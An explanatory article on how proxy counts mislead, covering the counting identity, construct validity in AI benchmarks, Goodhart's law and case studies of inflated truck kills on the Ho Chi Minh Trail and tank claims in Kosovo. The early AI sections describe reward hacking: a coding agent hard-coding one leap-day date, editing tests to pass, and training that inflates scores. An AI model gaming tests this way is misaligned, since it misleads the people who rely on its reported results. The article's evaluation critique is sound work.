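# Proxy metrics and automated counts in reports of AI capability and safety

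## What is a proxy count, and how can it mislead?

A proxy count is a tally of easily recorded events that people use in place of an outcome that is harder to observe. Reports about artificial intelligence rely heavily on such tallies, including how many tests a model's code passed, how many lines it wrote, how many dangerous requests it refused, and how many security holes it found. A machine can keep the tally for almost no money, but a skilled person usually needs some time to establish the target outcome, which is what the count is meant to indicate. Reports therefore tend to give the tally and leave readers to assume that the outcome improved with it.

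Suppose someone asks an AI coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) to fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The project comes with automated tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. The agent edits the code, the tests pass, and an automated grader (a short script that marks each attempt as success or failure) adds one to the number of faults repaired. The target outcome is a calendar that works on leap days and still does everything else it did before, but the grader has recorded only that a few tests passed.

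Independent verification is a check of the target outcome itself by someone who did not produce the count and who uses other evidence. A maintainer of the calendar project could read the agent's change, try several leap years by hand and look for damage elsewhere in the program. Rerunning the same tests would not qualify, even if someone else did it, because it would add no new evidence.

The grader can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it counts an event although the target outcome did not occur. Suppose the only leap-day test uses 29 February 2028, and the agent has written a special case for that date. The test passes and the tally goes up by one, but the program will crash again in 2032. A false negative occurs when the grader leaves out a target outcome that did occur. If the agent repairs the fault properly but words a message to the user differently from the exact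 sentence the test requires, the test fails and the repair is not counted.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 repairs and 80 of them work. The base rate, the true share of cases in which the target outcome occurs, is 40%. The tests pass 76 of the 80 working repairs, so their sensitivity, the share of real outcomes that the counter records, is 95%. They reject 96 of the 120 repairs that do not work, so their specificity, the share of cases without the outcome that the counter correctly leaves out, is 80%. The other 24 failed repairs pass, which brings the number of reported successes to 100. Only 76 of these are real, so the precision of the count, the share of reported successes that are real, is 76%. The reported success rate is 50%, although the true rate is 40%.

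### The counting identity

One line of arithmetic connects these quantities. Write q for the counted share, p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the real outcomes that the counter detects, and the second is the false alarms. For the 200 repairs, the identity gives 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.5. It is just arithmetic, so it holds for any yes-or-no counter, provided that Se and Sp are the rates for the same cases the counter checked.

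A detector's errors can greatly inflate the count of a rare event. If 100 of 100,000 chatbot conversations are harmful, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless conversations, which is 999. The total is 1,089, about eleven times the true number, and only about 8% of the flags are correct. The detector is about 99% accurate overall, but that figure is nearly useless here because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

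The same detector gives a very different picture when harm is more common:

| Harmful conversations per 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Total flagged | Flagged ÷ harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 1.9 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 45,500 | 0.91 | 99% |

When 10,000 conversations are harmful, the counter's total is 9,900, which is close only because its 1,000 missed cases and 900 false flags nearly cancel. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the counter flags the right conversations.

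Trends in the count can also mislead. If the number of harmful conversations doubles from 100 to 200, the count rises from 1,089 to 1,178, or about 8%. If harm instead stays constant and an update lowers the detector's specificity from 99% to 98%, the count nearly doubles, to 2,088. Someone who watched only the count would mistake the detector update for a large rise in harm and overlook the actual doubling. An evaluator who knows Se and Sp can solve the identity for p, but people have to measure both rates by checking cases by hand, including cases the detector didn't flag.

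### Ways for a count to depart from the truth

- The event is not the outcome. A line of code is text in a file, and a thousand lines can add up to a feature that nobody can use.
- The counter raises false alarms. When the outcome is rare, these can swamp the real cases, as they do with the 100 harmful conversations.
- The counter misses cases. A detector that searches for English phrases will pass over a harmful conversation in Tagalog.
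- One event enters the tally twice. Two scanning tools list the same security hole under different names, and the total goes up by two.
- The denominator is missing, or it moves. "Five hundred faults found" means one thing after 600 reports and another after 50,000. A count of refusals that doubles while traffic triples describes a falling rate of refusal.
- Somebody gains from a high count. A team that needs a good number will tend to settle doubtful cases upward, and it can do this one case at a time without ever feeling dishonest.
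- The measured party can act on the counter. A coding agent with permission to edit the test files can make the tests pass by changing the tests. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system obtains a high score by a route that does not do the intended task.

The identity accounts for false alarms and missed cases. It doesn't cover errors that come from counting a case more than once or from not knowing the total number of cases.

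### Construct validity

Many AI reports try to measure something vaguer than whether a calendar works, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Nobody can inspect a model's reasoning the way a maintainer inspects a repair. Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests of personality and intelligence. They call the unobservable attribute a construct, and a measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named for.

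The classic statement of the problem is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote that the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute "which is not 'operationally defined'", meaning that no agreed procedure settles it. Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. It doesn't establish that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Further evidence in the example makes ambition a poor explanation, since the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but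 hardly at all with social class or career aims.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to score their models. If two mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models' scores on one should correlate with their scores on the other (convergent validity), and more strongly than with their scores on history trivia (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates highly with every other, the scores don't justify the label "mathematics" and may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

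Benchmark designers often present no evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any such evidence, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3%, was exact matching, where a script checks whether the model's answer is identical to the stored one. The 53.4% is probably too high, since the reviewers accepted as evidence an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. It is also a count itself, and a fairly unreliable one, since agreement between reviewers on the 46 articles coded by two of them averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance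 and 1 is perfect.

An instrument can be more accurate than the human judgment used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more reliable than that sense. Different observers read it alike, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. A maintainer's verdict on a repair is also a fallible measurement, since maintainers get tired and disagree with each other. Independent verification is valuable because it is closer to the target outcome than the count is and has different weaknesses. When the two conflict, the evaluator has to examine both.

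### Repeatable and valid

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it, and valid if that result reflects what it is meant to measure. People easily assume that a reliable measure is also valid, because a number that comes out the same five times in a row seems trustworthy.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows how badly a proxy count can mislead. Mehta gave four AI models 50 real faults from open-source Python projects and let each model try each fault five times. The easily collected proxy was how often the agent submitted a patch, meaning a proposed change to the code. The better evidence was whether the patch passed the project's tests. (In the calendar example, tests are the proxy, because what counts as a proxy depends on what it replaces.) OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted a patch on every one of its 250 runs, and 44% of the patches passed. On 19 of the 50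 faults, all five of its patches failed.

The failed patches for a given fault resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated faults did, which suggests that the agent misread the problem in the same way on each attempt and that bad luck does not explain those 19. An operator who watched only submissions would have seen perfect consistency and would also have ranked the models wrongly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted least often, on 70% of runs, but still solved more than GPT-5 did, at 50%. Mehta also gave the agents faults that were already fixed, where the right response is to leave the code alone. The agents edited the correct code on 60 to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and every one of those edits would count as a success in a tally of submitted patches.

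A grader that applies a fixed rule can be consistently wrong, because it returns the same verdict on the same input every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an earlier review of agent benchmarks, which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. This could happen if the grader compares the final state of the booking database with the correct one, since an idle agent would then pass, on every run, any task where the correct response is to change nothing. Agreement between several graders doesn't rule out this kind of error. As Caban argues, raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

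A larger sample does not help, because it reduces only random error. If the agent with the 40% true success rate had attempted 200,000 repairs instead of 200, its reported rate under the same tests would still have been 50%, with a much smaller margin of error.

### Goodhart's law

The counter's error rates have stayed constant so far, but they may change once people start using the count to guide decisions. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

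Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that around 1970 he and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, people's incomes and interest rates. It held for a narrow measure of money called M1 and for a broad one called £M3, which included interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank chose £M3 as its main gauge. Partly because of this work, the authorities lifted their direct limits on bank lending in 1971. The banks then competed for deposits by raising the interest they offered, until some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money straight back. Doing so would have increased £M3 without anyone buying anything. The £M3 relationship broke down within a couple of years, while the one for M1 held. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the measure that broke down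 worst was nearly always the one the central bank had chosen.

Goodhart made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a 1975 conference paper. In the original wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Later versions are blunter. Hoskin (1996) writes in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and by 1997 Goodhart's own paraphrase had dropped the words "tend to".

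Goodhart's cautious original wording fits the evidence better than the later slogan. His critics blamed the episode on lax monetary policy rather than on a change in how banks behaved. Even the discredited £M3 kept some value as a signal, since it surged and fell before inflation did. Most British monetarists (economists who put the money supply at the centre of policy) trusted broad money more after the episode. Manheim and Garrabrant also write that a metric can be useful for improving a system up to a point, beyond which further optimisation achieves nothing or does harm. They distinguish several mechanisms behind the slogan, so an evaluator who knows that a count has become a target still does not know how far it has drifted from what it was meant to measure.

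The authorities who set a target can also have a motive to accept misleading figures. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's unsigned repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, says that they like to show they met the target, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

Pressure on a count appears in the counting identity as a change in Se or Sp. In the example of the 200 repairs, suppose the developer now trains the agent to make tests pass. The agent gets no better at repairing software, but it learns more tricks like the special case for 29 February 2028, and the tests' specificity falls from 80% to 50%. The tests still pass 76 of the 80 working repairs, but they now also pass 60 of the 120 broken ones. The reported success rate rises from 50% to 68%, although the number of working repairs is still 80.

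## Were the trucks reported destroyed on the Ho Chi Minh Trail destroyed?

From late 1968 until the spring of 1972, the United States Air Force tried to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads, footpaths and rivers through southern Laos that North Vietnam used to send soldiers and supplies to the war in the South. The Air Force ran seven bombing campaigns, all named Commando Hunt, and measured their results largely by counting trucks. Aircrews reported how many they had "destroyed or damaged", and Seventh Air Force, the headquarters in Saigon that ran the air war, added up the reports. For the four dry seasons, when most of the traffic moved, the total was 46,000 trucks.

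Many trucks certainly burned on the trail, but North Vietnam is very unlikely to have lost 46,000 of them. Even a correct figure would have been weak evidence about whether supplies were reaching the South, which was what the Air Force most wanted to know.

### From a sensor to an air strike

The campaigns produced two counts that are easy to confuse. Machines recorded sensor activations, and aircrews claimed trucks.

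The machine count came from a system code-named Igloo White. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the system had some 20,000 sensors along the trail, most of them dropped from aircraft. The most common type was a 25-pound dart that buried itself in the ground and detected vibration. Others hung from the trees by camouflaged parachutes and picked up sound. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. The batteries ran down after a few weeks, so crews had to fly back and drop replacements.

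A truck driving past a string of sensors set them off one after another. Their radio signals were too weak to reach the base at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so a circling aircraft relayed them. Two IBM computers at the base held a map of the trail and the position of every sensor. If the sensors went off in order, analysts interpreted the sequence as a moving convoy and worked out its speed, direction and position a few minutes later. Strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes.

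Nobody at Nakhon Phanom saw the trucks, because the system relied on sensors that Brigadier General William Evans, who explained it to reporters in 1971, described as "listening—not viewing—devices". The sensors couldn't fix a truck's exact position, so the aircraft sent in response used weapons that covered a whole area. They also couldn't show whether those weapons had hit anything. According to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of a 1971 Air Force report, the sensors often registered activity just after a strike, but analysts had trouble telling whether it came from the bombs, exploding cargo or people moving about. The Air Force never entered a sensor reading in its database as confirmed damage.

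The kill tally was therefore based on aircrews' claims, and the published totals don't show how many of the trucks the sensors had helped to find. In the record season of 1970–71, the sensors may have helped to find only a minority. *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971), an official Air Force study, credits 61% of that season's claims to the AC-130, a cargo plane with side-firing cannon and its own night cameras and heat detectors. AC-130 crews received reports from Nakhon Phanom but mostly found their own targets. One technique, Commando Bolt, did depend directly on the sensors. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, quotes a General Slay, who did not think anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" with it.

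A small trial in January 1970 is one of the few cases where sensor activations can be compared with trucks that observers saw. For ten days, crews in light observation aircraft used portable receivers to read two strings of sensors directly. They logged 402 activations, which they grouped into 31 sequences that looked like trucks. They or a colleague went to look at 15 of the sequences and saw 31 trucks. Aircraft attacked 13 of the trucks, and the observers reported 11 destroyed. The trial shows that a large number of activations can correspond to few trucks. It doesn't measure false alarms, because one truck sets off several sensors and nobody checked the other 16 sequences.

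### Frogs, lightning and recorded engines

Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals all set off the vibration sensors. Frogs were a particular nuisance.

Figures on how often this happened are scarce. One comes from a 1971 trial of a new sensor that detected radio noise from a petrol engine's ignition. Between 27 March and 3 June, the Air Force placed 44 of these over strings of older sensors that already worked well, to compare the results. About 80% of the activations matched a sequence from the older sensors, another 12% pointed to diesel vehicles, and 8% were false alarms from weather and lightning. These percentages don't quite fit together, because the new sensor could not detect diesel engines and so the diesel vehicles can't be a share of its activations. It also isn't clear which sensors raised the false alarms. The Air Force was checking one sensor against another rather than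 against trucks that somebody had seen. The 8% is a rough figure for some reliable strings over ten weeks, and the rate elsewhere on the trail could have been very different.

The same trial showed the value of a second kind of evidence. Technicians at Nakhon Phanom could switch on microphones near suspected truck parks. They detected trucks 6% of the time when they did so at random, but confirmed trucks 50% of the time when they waited for an engine sensor to go off first.

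The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. One of their generals, Dinh Duc Thieu, said that they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run by the gentler dive of the aircraft and the slower descent of whatever it released. Soldiers who had seen roughly where a sensor landed could destroy it, avoid it or deceive it, perhaps, Nalty suggests, by just playing a recording of truck noises. They also drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, since some sensors detected people by the chemicals in sweat and urine. (Not every encounter was tactical. One microphone picked up a sergeant ordering a soldier up a tree to fetch its parachute, because he wanted the cloth for his girlfriend's dress.)

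They did not jam the radio link, although American planners had thought it extremely vulnerable. Interference did interrupt the signals several times in 1970 and 1971, once for 90 minutes. Investigators looked into 29 such incidents and found that the interference tended to coincide with American bombers and their escorts jamming enemy radar.

The sensors also missed trucks. In April 1971 the sensor strings covered only 3.5% of the motorable roads in Laos. They must have covered a larger share of the traffic, since planners put them at bottlenecks, but North Vietnamese engineers kept building bypasses, and the Americans never found some of the roads.

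None of these errors alone added a truck to the kill tally. A frog could trigger a sensor and cause an aircraft to be sent to an empty stretch of road, but someone still had to claim a kill.

### The rules for a kill

AC-130 crews hunted at night, usually firing from about 9,500 feet, and judged the results through their own sensors. Hardly any friendly troops were on the ground to look at the wrecks, as inspectors later did after some other air campaigns. The crews needed a rule for turning what they saw into a claim, and in the spring of 1971 the Air Force changed it:

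| What the crew observed | Claim before 1 May 1971 | Claim from 1 May 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit by a 40mm or 20mm shell, then a secondary explosion or fire | Destroyed | Destroyed, if the fire was sustained or something exploded |
| Direct hit by a 40mm shell, no fire | Destroyed | Damaged |
| Direct hit by a 20mm shell, no fire | Damaged | Damaged |
| 40mm shell "one mil low", no fire | Damaged | No claim |

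A secondary explosion comes from the target itself, such as a cargo of ammunition going off. A mil is an angle that spans about one-thousandth of the distance to the target. At a range of 12,000 feet, a shell that was "one mil low" missed the aiming point by about 12 feet, and until May 1971 a miss that close was enough to count the truck as damaged.

The Air Force already defined a destroyed truck as, roughly, one that nobody could use or repair after the strike. The old gunship rule did not match that definition. Cole gives the example of a truck full of rice that takes a 40mm shell in the cargo bed. The crew would have claimed it as destroyed, but the rice would probably have absorbed most of the blast and left the truck only damaged.

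Air Force engineers had reported much the same in March, after firing tests with the 40mm gun. They classed a truck that took a direct hit without a secondary explosion as damaged, which meant it had a 90% chance of needing more than an hour of repairs. So a truck that a crew had reported destroyed might be back on the road fairly soon.

By late April, crews had claimed over 20,000 trucks for the season. A liaison officer reported that Seventh Air Force was "really concerned" about the claims. If the intelligence estimates were right, North Vietnam "should be out of rolling stock". "The trucks continue to roll however," he added. On 28 April the commander of Seventh Air Force met his staff and several AC-130 crew members to discuss the problem. They concluded that the crews were reporting honestly and accurately, and that the criteria were at fault.

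Nalty quotes the commander of a special operations unit who suspected that the airborne observers "are telling commanders what they want to hear". Squadrons also kept records of their best nights. One AC-130 crew set its squadron's record on 14 January 1971 by claiming 58 trucks destroyed and seven damaged in three hours. But the rule alone could have inflated the count a good deal, even if every crew member had been honest.

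### Eight trucks at Bien Hoa

On 12 May 1971, less than two weeks after the new rule took effect, the Air Force tested it on an army firing range at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. The targets were eight salvage American army trucks. Some had their engines running and two carried fuel. An AC-130 attacked them with the tactics and ammunition that crews used over Laos, and people then examined the trucks up close.

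The gunship hit seven of the eight trucks. The two with fuel aboard burned. Seventh Air Force concluded from the test as a whole that a sustained fire destroys a truck, that a direct hit without such a fire causes anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage, and that a near miss does little more than puncture tyres. Diesel in a truck's own tank did not ignite even when the rest of the truck was burning.

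Cole does not record what the crew would have claimed or which gun hit which truck. If 40mm shells struck all seven trucks and only the fuel carriers burned, all seven would have counted as destroyed under the old rule. Under the new rule, two would have counted as destroyed and five as damaged. On those assumptions, the old rule would have overstated the number of destroyed trucks by a factor of three and a half.

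That is an upper limit, and eight trucks can't establish an error rate for a campaign. Some of the other five may have been beyond repair. The testers also chose how many trucks carried fuel, and a convoy loaded with ammunition would burn far more readily than empty trucks. Cole adds that the ground at Bien Hoa was muddy that day, which would have smothered shells that landed short, while the roads in Laos were often dry. Crews had also seen trucks blow up after misses of three or four mils. The new rule could therefore miss real damage, and a rice truck with a wrecked engine would never count as destroyed.

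In the weeks after the change, the share of attacked trucks that AC-130 crews reported as destroyed or damaged hardly fell. The new rule moved a direct hit without fire from "destroyed" to "damaged", and the headline figure combined the two. Trucks reported as destroyed did become a smaller part of the total, and claims per flight fell even after analysts allowed for the weather and lighter wet-season traffic.

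The Air Force also tried to check the crews' claims against video. AC-130 crews taped what their television and infrared sensors showed, and photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits. Some of the unverified hits may have been real, because fires and explosions blinded the cameras and may have hidden some of the surest kills. Even a verified hit didn't establish that a truck was destroyed, since Bien Hoa had shown that a hit could do much less damage than that.

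### More trucks than North Vietnam had

The published claims roughly doubled between the second dry season and the third. The last two columns apply the discounts that sceptical officials used.

| Dry season | Claimed destroyed or damaged | After a 30% discount | After a 75% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

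The 30% comes from the staff of a Senate subcommittee, who wrote in April 1971 that most American officials did not take the figures seriously and that even Air Force officers discounted them by about that much. The staff also noted that the latest year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. General William Momyer, who had commanded Seventh Air Force until mid-1968, later said that claims had at times exceeded the total truck inventory "by a factor of two". The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75%.

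The embassy's estimate is weaker evidence against the claims than it seems, because it covered the trucks that existed at one time, while the claims accumulated over months. If North Vietnam replaced trucks as fast as it lost them, it could lose more in a year than it owned at any one time. "Damaged" trucks could also be repaired and counted again. A truck hit in January, repaired in a day and hit again in March would add two to the tally without North Vietnam losing a truck.

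Imports make a better check, because North Vietnam got its trucks from abroad. By Nalty's figures it acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 through 1970, or fewer than 18,000 in all. Unless the fleet shrank, it can't have lost more trucks than it took in. The claims for the three dry seasons in the table add up to 36,000. The periods don't match exactly, and deliveries in early 1971 would raise the limit somewhat, but about half the claims seem to have been for trucks that returned to service, that crews counted more than once, or that nobody had put out of action. Losses on the trail were probably below the import limit, since trucks also wear out and crash.

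The claims for 1970–71 are the hardest to believe. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated in the spring of 1971 that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. If every truck claimed that season had been permanently lost, North Vietnam would have had to replace that entire fleet about six times in under seven months.

The defenders of the count also had some good points. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, calls the 75% discount arbitrary, and its account gives no sign that the agencies based the figure on an examination of wrecks. The CIA said that its agents among the enemy contradicted the claims, but their reports could also be wrong. According to the magazine, aircrews tended to claim too much, while people in intelligence tended to accept too little of what was claimed.

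An earlier CIA memorandum, *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), suggests a discount nearer 55% than 75%. Written for Henry Kissinger at the White House, it warned that pilot reports were "almost inevitably subject to wide margins of error" and put "effective truck losses" in the 1969–70 dry season at 24 a day. Over the campaign's 181 days that comes to about 4,300, or 44% of the 9,839 trucks that crews had claimed. The comparison is loose because the memorandum doesn't define "effective". The memorandum also noted that truck claims for the 1970 wet season were up by about 25% on the year before, while reports of secondary explosions and fires were down by 25%. One would expect more fires if crews had really been destroying more loaded trucks.

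Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, offers the best defence of the claims. He found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported and the number that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He thought this showed that the claims were accurate enough to be of some worth, but not that they were proven. His comparison is more plausible than one with the combined total because it uses only trucks claimed as destroyed. But it fits the record season poorly. The AC-130 squadron alone claimed 10,319 trucks destroyed between November 1970 and April 1971, well above a year's imports at the earlier rate.

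North Vietnam's truck orders jumped in 1971, when it asked the Soviet Union alone for as many trucks as it had obtained from all its suppliers in 1970. Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely stocking up for the offensive it launched in March 1972 than replacing heavy losses, since its imports of all kinds nearly tripled in 1971, far more than it needed to replace what the bombing had destroyed. Import figures can put an upper limit on how many trucks North Vietnam could have lost, but they can't establish that it lost that many.

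### Did dead trucks mean fewer supplies?

Even if the crews had been right about every truck, the number destroyed would still have been a proxy for the Air Force's goal, which was to keep food, fuel and ammunition from reaching the South.

Estimates of how much cargo got through varied widely. Just after the 1970–71 campaign, Seventh Air Force reported that 60,158 tons had entered Laos and that the bombing had destroyed, or forced the enemy to use up, all but 11.7% of it. Momyer, looking back on the same season, thought that about a quarter had reached the troops. Thomas Thayer, who ran the analysis of the war for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, thought that more than two-thirds of what started down the trail arrived. George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said that air power could impede "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. These estimates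 don't all cover the same period, but that can't explain much of the gap between Seventh Air Force's and Momyer's, which describe the same season. An exact count of wrecked trucks would have helped only a little, because it would not have shown what each truck had been carrying or how much cargo had gone by river, pipeline or bicycle.

Trucks were also among the easier things for North Vietnam to replace, since its allies supplied them. Leonard Sullivan, a senior research official at the Pentagon, predicted in 1971 that the next dry-season campaign would destroy about 1% of the trucks that China and the Soviet Union built in a year. He thought the enemy was still getting enough supplies through to fight at "a level of activity of his own choosing". Drivers were harder to replace, and they abandoned their trucks when they had to so that they would survive to drive another.

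Some of those involved thought the campaign had worked. Momyer pointed out that North Vietnam mounted no major attack in the spring of 1971, when American troops were leaving and the South was at its most vulnerable. Herman Gilster, a former Air Force analyst, later argued that the flow of supplies had fallen sharply after the 1969–70 season, and that Hanoi may have invaded in 1972 because its stocks in the South were about to run too low. But from the air, an army short of ammunition can look the same as one waiting for its enemy to go home. A Pentagon review group considered both explanations and could not choose between them. Nalty, an official Air Force historian with no obvious reason to play down the service's achievements, concludes that the bombing increased the burden of the war on North Vietnam and altered the timing of its operations, but never disrupted the supply system enough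 to change Hanoi's plans.

The invasion of March 1972 also embarrassed the people who ran the sensors, because North Vietnamese tanks, trucks and artillery appeared in the South in numbers that nobody at Nakhon Phanom had predicted. General Lucius Clay, the commander of Pacific Air Forces, asked his analysts how they had missed so many. One of them, C. V. Sturdevant, answered that much of the equipment had probably travelled at least part of the way on roads "that we don't know about", where nobody had dropped sensors.

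## What did inspectors find after other wartime claims of success?

Nobody could count the wrecks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail after a raid, but inspectors could in Kosovo in 1999. They arrived weeks late and found far fewer wrecks than the pilots' claims implied. Investigators also re-examined the US Army's announced success rate for its Patriot missile in 1991, the hits British bomber crews reported in 1941, and American units' counts of enemy dead in Vietnam. All these claims were reduced or lost much of their support, but in some cases nobody knows by how much.

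### Tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Many missions targeted tanks and guns. On 10 June the Pentagon announced that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars. Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, writes that inspectors found far fewer wrecks. The Yugoslav commander admitted to losing 13 tanks, but he also claimed that his forces had shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when they had shot down two.

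General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, ordered a reassessment. About 200 people spent nine weeks on it, led by Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force. They started from 1,955 missions in which pilots claimed to have hit a target (CBS News, 1999). In September NATO cut the tank figure to 93, including self-propelled guns, which look much like tanks from the air.

The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the breakdown of the pilots' 181 claims to have hit a tank or self-propelled gun:

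| What the assessors concluded | Claims |
|---|---|
| Inspectors found a wreck | 26 |
| No wreck, but other evidence supported the claim | 67 |
| Another report already covered the same hit | 19 |
| The target was a decoy | 9 |
| Nothing confirmed the claim | 60 |

At least 28 of the claims were duplicates or decoys and should not have added a vehicle to the tally. The precision of the pilots' count was 85% if all the unconfirmed claims were real hits, and 14% if only the wrecks were. NATO's figure of 93 implies 51%. These percentages differ only in how many of the other 127 claims, which left no wreck, are counted as real hits.

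A British minister told Parliament that "successfully struck", as applied to the 93 vehicles, meant "destroyed or damaged", and that the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns (Hansard, 2000). The gap was wider for armoured personnel carriers, with 153 reported struck and only 12 confirmed by wreckage. Corley's criterion was looser than the minister's. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002) reports that he counted a strike as successful if an aircraft had delivered its weapons on what appeared to be a valid target. Air Force Magazine's *Aerospace World* later lost the distinction between struck and destroyed, reporting that NATO had "destroyed" 93 tanks.

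### One further source

Corley's team accepted a pilot's report if at least one other source supported it. Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a former Air Force consultant on the campaign, says the team used fifteen kinds of supporting source. These included cockpit video, pictures taken after the strike, intelligence reports, and statements from forward air controllers, the pilots who found targets and directed other aircraft to them.

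The rule was strict in some ways, and about half of the pilots' reports failed it. The team logged a reported hit as a repeat if it was within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike, which may have removed some real hits.

But a strike needed only one supporting source to be accepted, and 55% of the accepted strikes had only one. John Barry of *Newsweek*, who had seen Air Force documents, objected in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that in just over four in ten of those cases, the only support was a flash picked up by an infrared satellite. That would be more than a fifth of all accepted strikes. A flash shows that a bomb went off, but leaves the pilot's word as the only evidence that it hit a tank.

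Stephen Aubin, defending the Air Force in the same exchange, replied that wherever the team relied on one source, that source was strong enough "to erase all doubt". He did not mention the flashes. Lambeth, whose study the Air Force commissioned, also writes that many of the hits were validated by only one source each, such as a satellite's infrared detection.

Forward air controllers also dropped bombs, and a controller's statement about his own attack was hardly independent. Phil Haun, who flew as a controller, carried out 73 strikes himself. A controller's statement could still be valuable if he had watched somebody else's attack.

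Artillery hits were even harder to verify. Pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, but according to Barry, NATO's own analysis centre thought they might have hit 341 at most. Corley's team accepted 389. The inspectors in Kosovo had not surveyed artillery positions because Air Force intelligence could not confirm that the positions had held any guns.

### The draft that *Newsweek* obtained

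In May 2000 *Newsweek* published figures from a draft by the team that had visited the bombed sites, and accused the Air Force of suppressing it. According to Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, the draft listed 58 accurate strikes, about 8% of the 744 that NATO had "confirmed" by the end of the war. The comparison is rough, since 744 matches neither the total of the Pentagon's three categories in June (790) nor the total of NATO's in September (635).

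*Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) gave the Air Force's account. The draft was a working paper on mobile targets, and Corley's team had combined its findings with other evidence. The inspectors were studying the weapons' effects from what remained and had not tried to account for every successful strike. They reached the sites between four weeks and three months after the attacks. By then, on the Air Force's account, Yugoslav troops had taken away everything they could use or repair, and the 26 wrecks were only the vehicles that nobody thought worth moving.

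This argument is reasonable, and it can be tested. A tank weighs about 40 tons, so if troops dragged dozens of damaged ones to the nearest road, they should have left marks.

Nardulli and colleagues report that the inspectors visited almost all the sites named in the pilots' reports and found no drag marks. Barry quoted the draft to the same effect, and added that the inspectors had found no debris in the craters. He could believe that an army would tow away damaged vehicles, but not that it would "vacuum every crater". Nardulli and colleagues also point out that Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters and were under constant threat of air attack, so it is unclear why they would have risked recovering equipment that no longer worked.

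Corley told reporters the opposite. He described scarred earth leading from bomb craters to roads and showed video of transporters carrying vehicles under tarpaulins. Defenders of the assessment said Yugoslavia had about a hundred transporters. Both sides were describing the same province in the same summer, so at least one must have been badly wrong about the marks on the ground.

Accounts differ even on the size of the inspection. Nardulli and colleagues describe 30 people who went almost everywhere, while Lambeth describes 67 who investigated some 60% of the claimed hits on mobile targets. One figure may include people inspecting bridges and buildings.

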